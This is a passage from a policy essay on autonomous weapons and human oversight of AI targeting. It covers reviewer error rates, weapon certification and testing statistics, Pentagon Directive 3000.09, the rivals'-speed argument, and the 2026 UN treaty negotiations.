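| Good proposals lost | 0 | 90 | 90 |

Both groups of reviewers could truthfully say that a person approved every target. But the careful group removes most of the danger, while the careless group barely changes the error rate. Staff who rejected one proposal in ten at random would approve 90 wrong targets among 900, or 10%. Review lowers the share of wrong targets only if reviewers are more likely to reject a bad proposal than a good one.

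Even the careless reviewers may be worth having. They reject 90 good proposals to stop 20 bad ones, or 4.5 for each, and many people would accept that if the bad ones include schools. But they still let 80 wrong targets through, and a commander may attack more because humans appear to have checked the targets. A commander who distrusted the software and attacked a random 500 of its proposals without review would hit about 50 wrong targets instead of 80.

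A second reviewer helps only if the two reviewers make different mistakes. If the second were as careful as the first group and fully independent, four wrong targets would remain among 733. A second reviewer who sees the first one's approval on the screen, or relies on the same database, will catch fewer errors. A military could test its reviewers by adding proposals it knows are wrong to the queue during exercises and counting how many they reject.

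### Certifying a weapon before use

Cummings would replace meaningful human control with "meaningful human certification". A senior person would first certify that a target is legitimate and set the conditions for attacking it. The maker and the military would have to prove that the weapon can identify and attack such targets better than people in similar circumstances. The weapon would have to respond to changes, obey the rules of engagement and resist hacking. Cummings also wants to end American manufacturers' legal protection against claims over battlefield accidents.

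This lets people make the decision earlier, when they have time to think, as a ship's officers do when they set the conditions for automatic fire. But Cummings admits that engineers do not know how to test such systems for every kind of error or predict how they will behave in unforeseen conditions.

To be 95% confident that a weapon attacks the wrong thing in fewer than one in 1,000 encounters, testers need about 3,000 independent tests without an error. A weapon with an error rate of one in 1,000 would have about a 5% chance of passing them all. To be equally confident that the rate is below Patriot's in 2003, when it shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 flights, testers would need about 61,000 tests without an error. They can run that many in simulation, but only for conditions they thought of. A software update or a new enemy disguise can also make the old results irrelevant.

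Certification also fails if nobody does the work it requires. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, surveyed officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects and published the results in October 2026. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's tenets for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring their system after deployment. The division that helps staff apply the tenets had filled only three of its ten authorised posts.

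Certifying a weapon requires people to check it and keep checking it, and the survey found too few such people. However, the sample is small, some of the projects were at an early stage, and the tenets are guidance rather than a test that a weapon must pass.

### The argument from rivals' speed

Supporters of delegation argue that militaries may have no choice, because if an enemy's machines decide faster than people can, the side that waits for human approval will lose engagements, and eventually perhaps the war. The Pentagon made a version of this argument in targeting doctrine it revised in April 2026 without telling the public. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the doctrine says that the speed of war and adversaries' advances "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", but also warns of serious moral and legal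 dilemmas. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that Russia learns from every engagement with its V2U drone, that the United States cannot match this by deliberating, and that "Indefinite caution is not a neutral posture". It also says that nobody has fielded a drone with true autonomy from start to finish, which seems to conflict with its statement that Russia is fielding fully autonomous systems. One of its recommendations is to start experimenting with autonomy in American training exercises, which would not require the military to delegate decisions in war.

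Jamming is a better reason for autonomy than speed is. Most drones depend on a link to an operator, and if the enemy cuts it, nobody can approve an attack, however much time there is. There is still a choice about what the drone does next. It could attack whatever it finds, continue only against a target the operator had already chosen, or turn back.

Sharkey answered the speed argument in 2014 by arguing that new weapons spread quickly, so no country would keep its advantage for long. Rivals would develop countermeasures, and nobody could predict how their weapons would interact. This is a good reason to doubt that autonomous weapons bring lasting security, but a country whose enemy gets them first could still lose a war before the advantage fades.

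The expected-loss rule supports a more limited reply. A rival's speed makes delay more harmful only where the rival can exploit the delay, as with an incoming missile or a swarm of drones. This does not apply to a building that has been on a target list for years, and faster Iranian software would not have shortened the time American analysts had to look at Minab before the war. The speed argument therefore supports delegating some targeting decisions, but not all of them.

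Summers concedes that Western militaries cannot keep their present form of oversight while choosing targets at machine speed. He wants them to redesign oversight, partly by using the same technology, and argues that good oversight is a strategic advantage because alliances depend on legitimacy. His argument is plausible, but this advantage is much harder to measure than the time a computer saves.

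If each side would prefer mutual restraint but fears that the other will cheat, the race is a reason for a treaty. Compliance would be hard to verify, because a weapon that waits for approval and one that does not may differ only in a software setting. Patriot, for example, has both modes. Amoroso and Tamburrini want any treaty to include transparency and verification, which it needs in order to work.

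### The American directive

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09. The Pentagon issued it in 2012 and, as of March 2026, had last updated it in January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). According to CSIS, the directive counts a weapon as autonomous if, once switched on, it can choose and attack targets without further input from an operator. The 2012 version requires designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not specify a level.

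CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* says that the directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a "human in the loop", a phrase that did not appear in Pentagon policy at the time. Instead, senior officials must review any proposed autonomous weapon that is not exempt. The directive is therefore closest to Cummings's certification rule, but it does not require proof that the weapon does better than people. Breaking Defense reports that officials can also waive most of the 2023 version's review steps for "urgent military need".

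Pentagon officials have described the directive differently. One told NOTUS in 2026 that, under the directive, "a human operator has always been in the loop" (*The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). That may describe American practice, but it is not what CSIS found in the text. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* says people routinely confuse the directive's weapon categories, and recommends tighter definitions.

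Outsiders cannot tell how strict the reviews are. Before the 2023 revision, the responsible official, Michael Horowitz, confirmed that no part of the Pentagon had yet triggered the full review process, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that after the revision, officials repeatedly refused to say which weapons had been reviewed.

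The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered another update to the directive within 90 days of 5 June, and annual reviews after that. CSIS wants the new version to cover software that selects targets and directs weapons, as well as drones and munitions. But its proposed definition applies only to software that can attack "without further intervention by a human operator". Read literally, that would exclude Maven if an officer clicks to approve each target. Yet CSIS also says that the directive should cover any software whose actions can lead to a kill.

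The Pentagon is reorganising to use more autonomous weapons. In *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, Vincent (2026) reports plans for a new command that would begin operating by 1 October 2027. The mission Vincent quotes is to build and sustain cheap unmanned forces on a large scale and to win "the cost exchange", with no mention of human control.

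### The Red Cross and the UN talks

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a binding treaty that would ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and restrict the rest, according to *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026). A ship's missile defence could remain legal under restrictions. A weapon that targeted soldiers would be illegal even if it made fewer mistakes than soldiers in trials, so the ICRC's position conflicts with Heller's rule on this point.

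Governments have discussed such a treaty for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement with protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) explains that the laws of war already apply to autonomous weapons. A new protocol would add specific bans and restrictions.

On 4 September 2026 a group of government experts on autonomous weapons adopted its final report by consensus, its chair told a United Nations meeting. The group agreed on elements of a possible instrument but not on whether it should be legally binding. By August more than 70 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft text, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat*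 (2026) called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol.

The convention's review conference, held in Geneva from 16 November, ended early on 21 November with a two-year mandate for the experts to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form. About 100 countries had wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to the Greek news site InfoCom. The convention's 128 states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC called the result a missed opportunity and noted that, in a UN General Assembly committee the month before, 163 states had supported negotiations.

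InfoCom reports that some observers and former military officials think states should be prepared to consider a process outside the existing UN framework. That would remove the veto, but the countries that make many of the weapons could stay out.

A treaty could also fail to cover much of the current problem. A News and Human Rights Watch both describe autonomous weapons as those that select and attack targets without human input at that stage. The software behind the Minab strike does not fit that definition because people approved the target, so a ban on autonomous weapons would not have required anyone to look at a recent photograph of the school.
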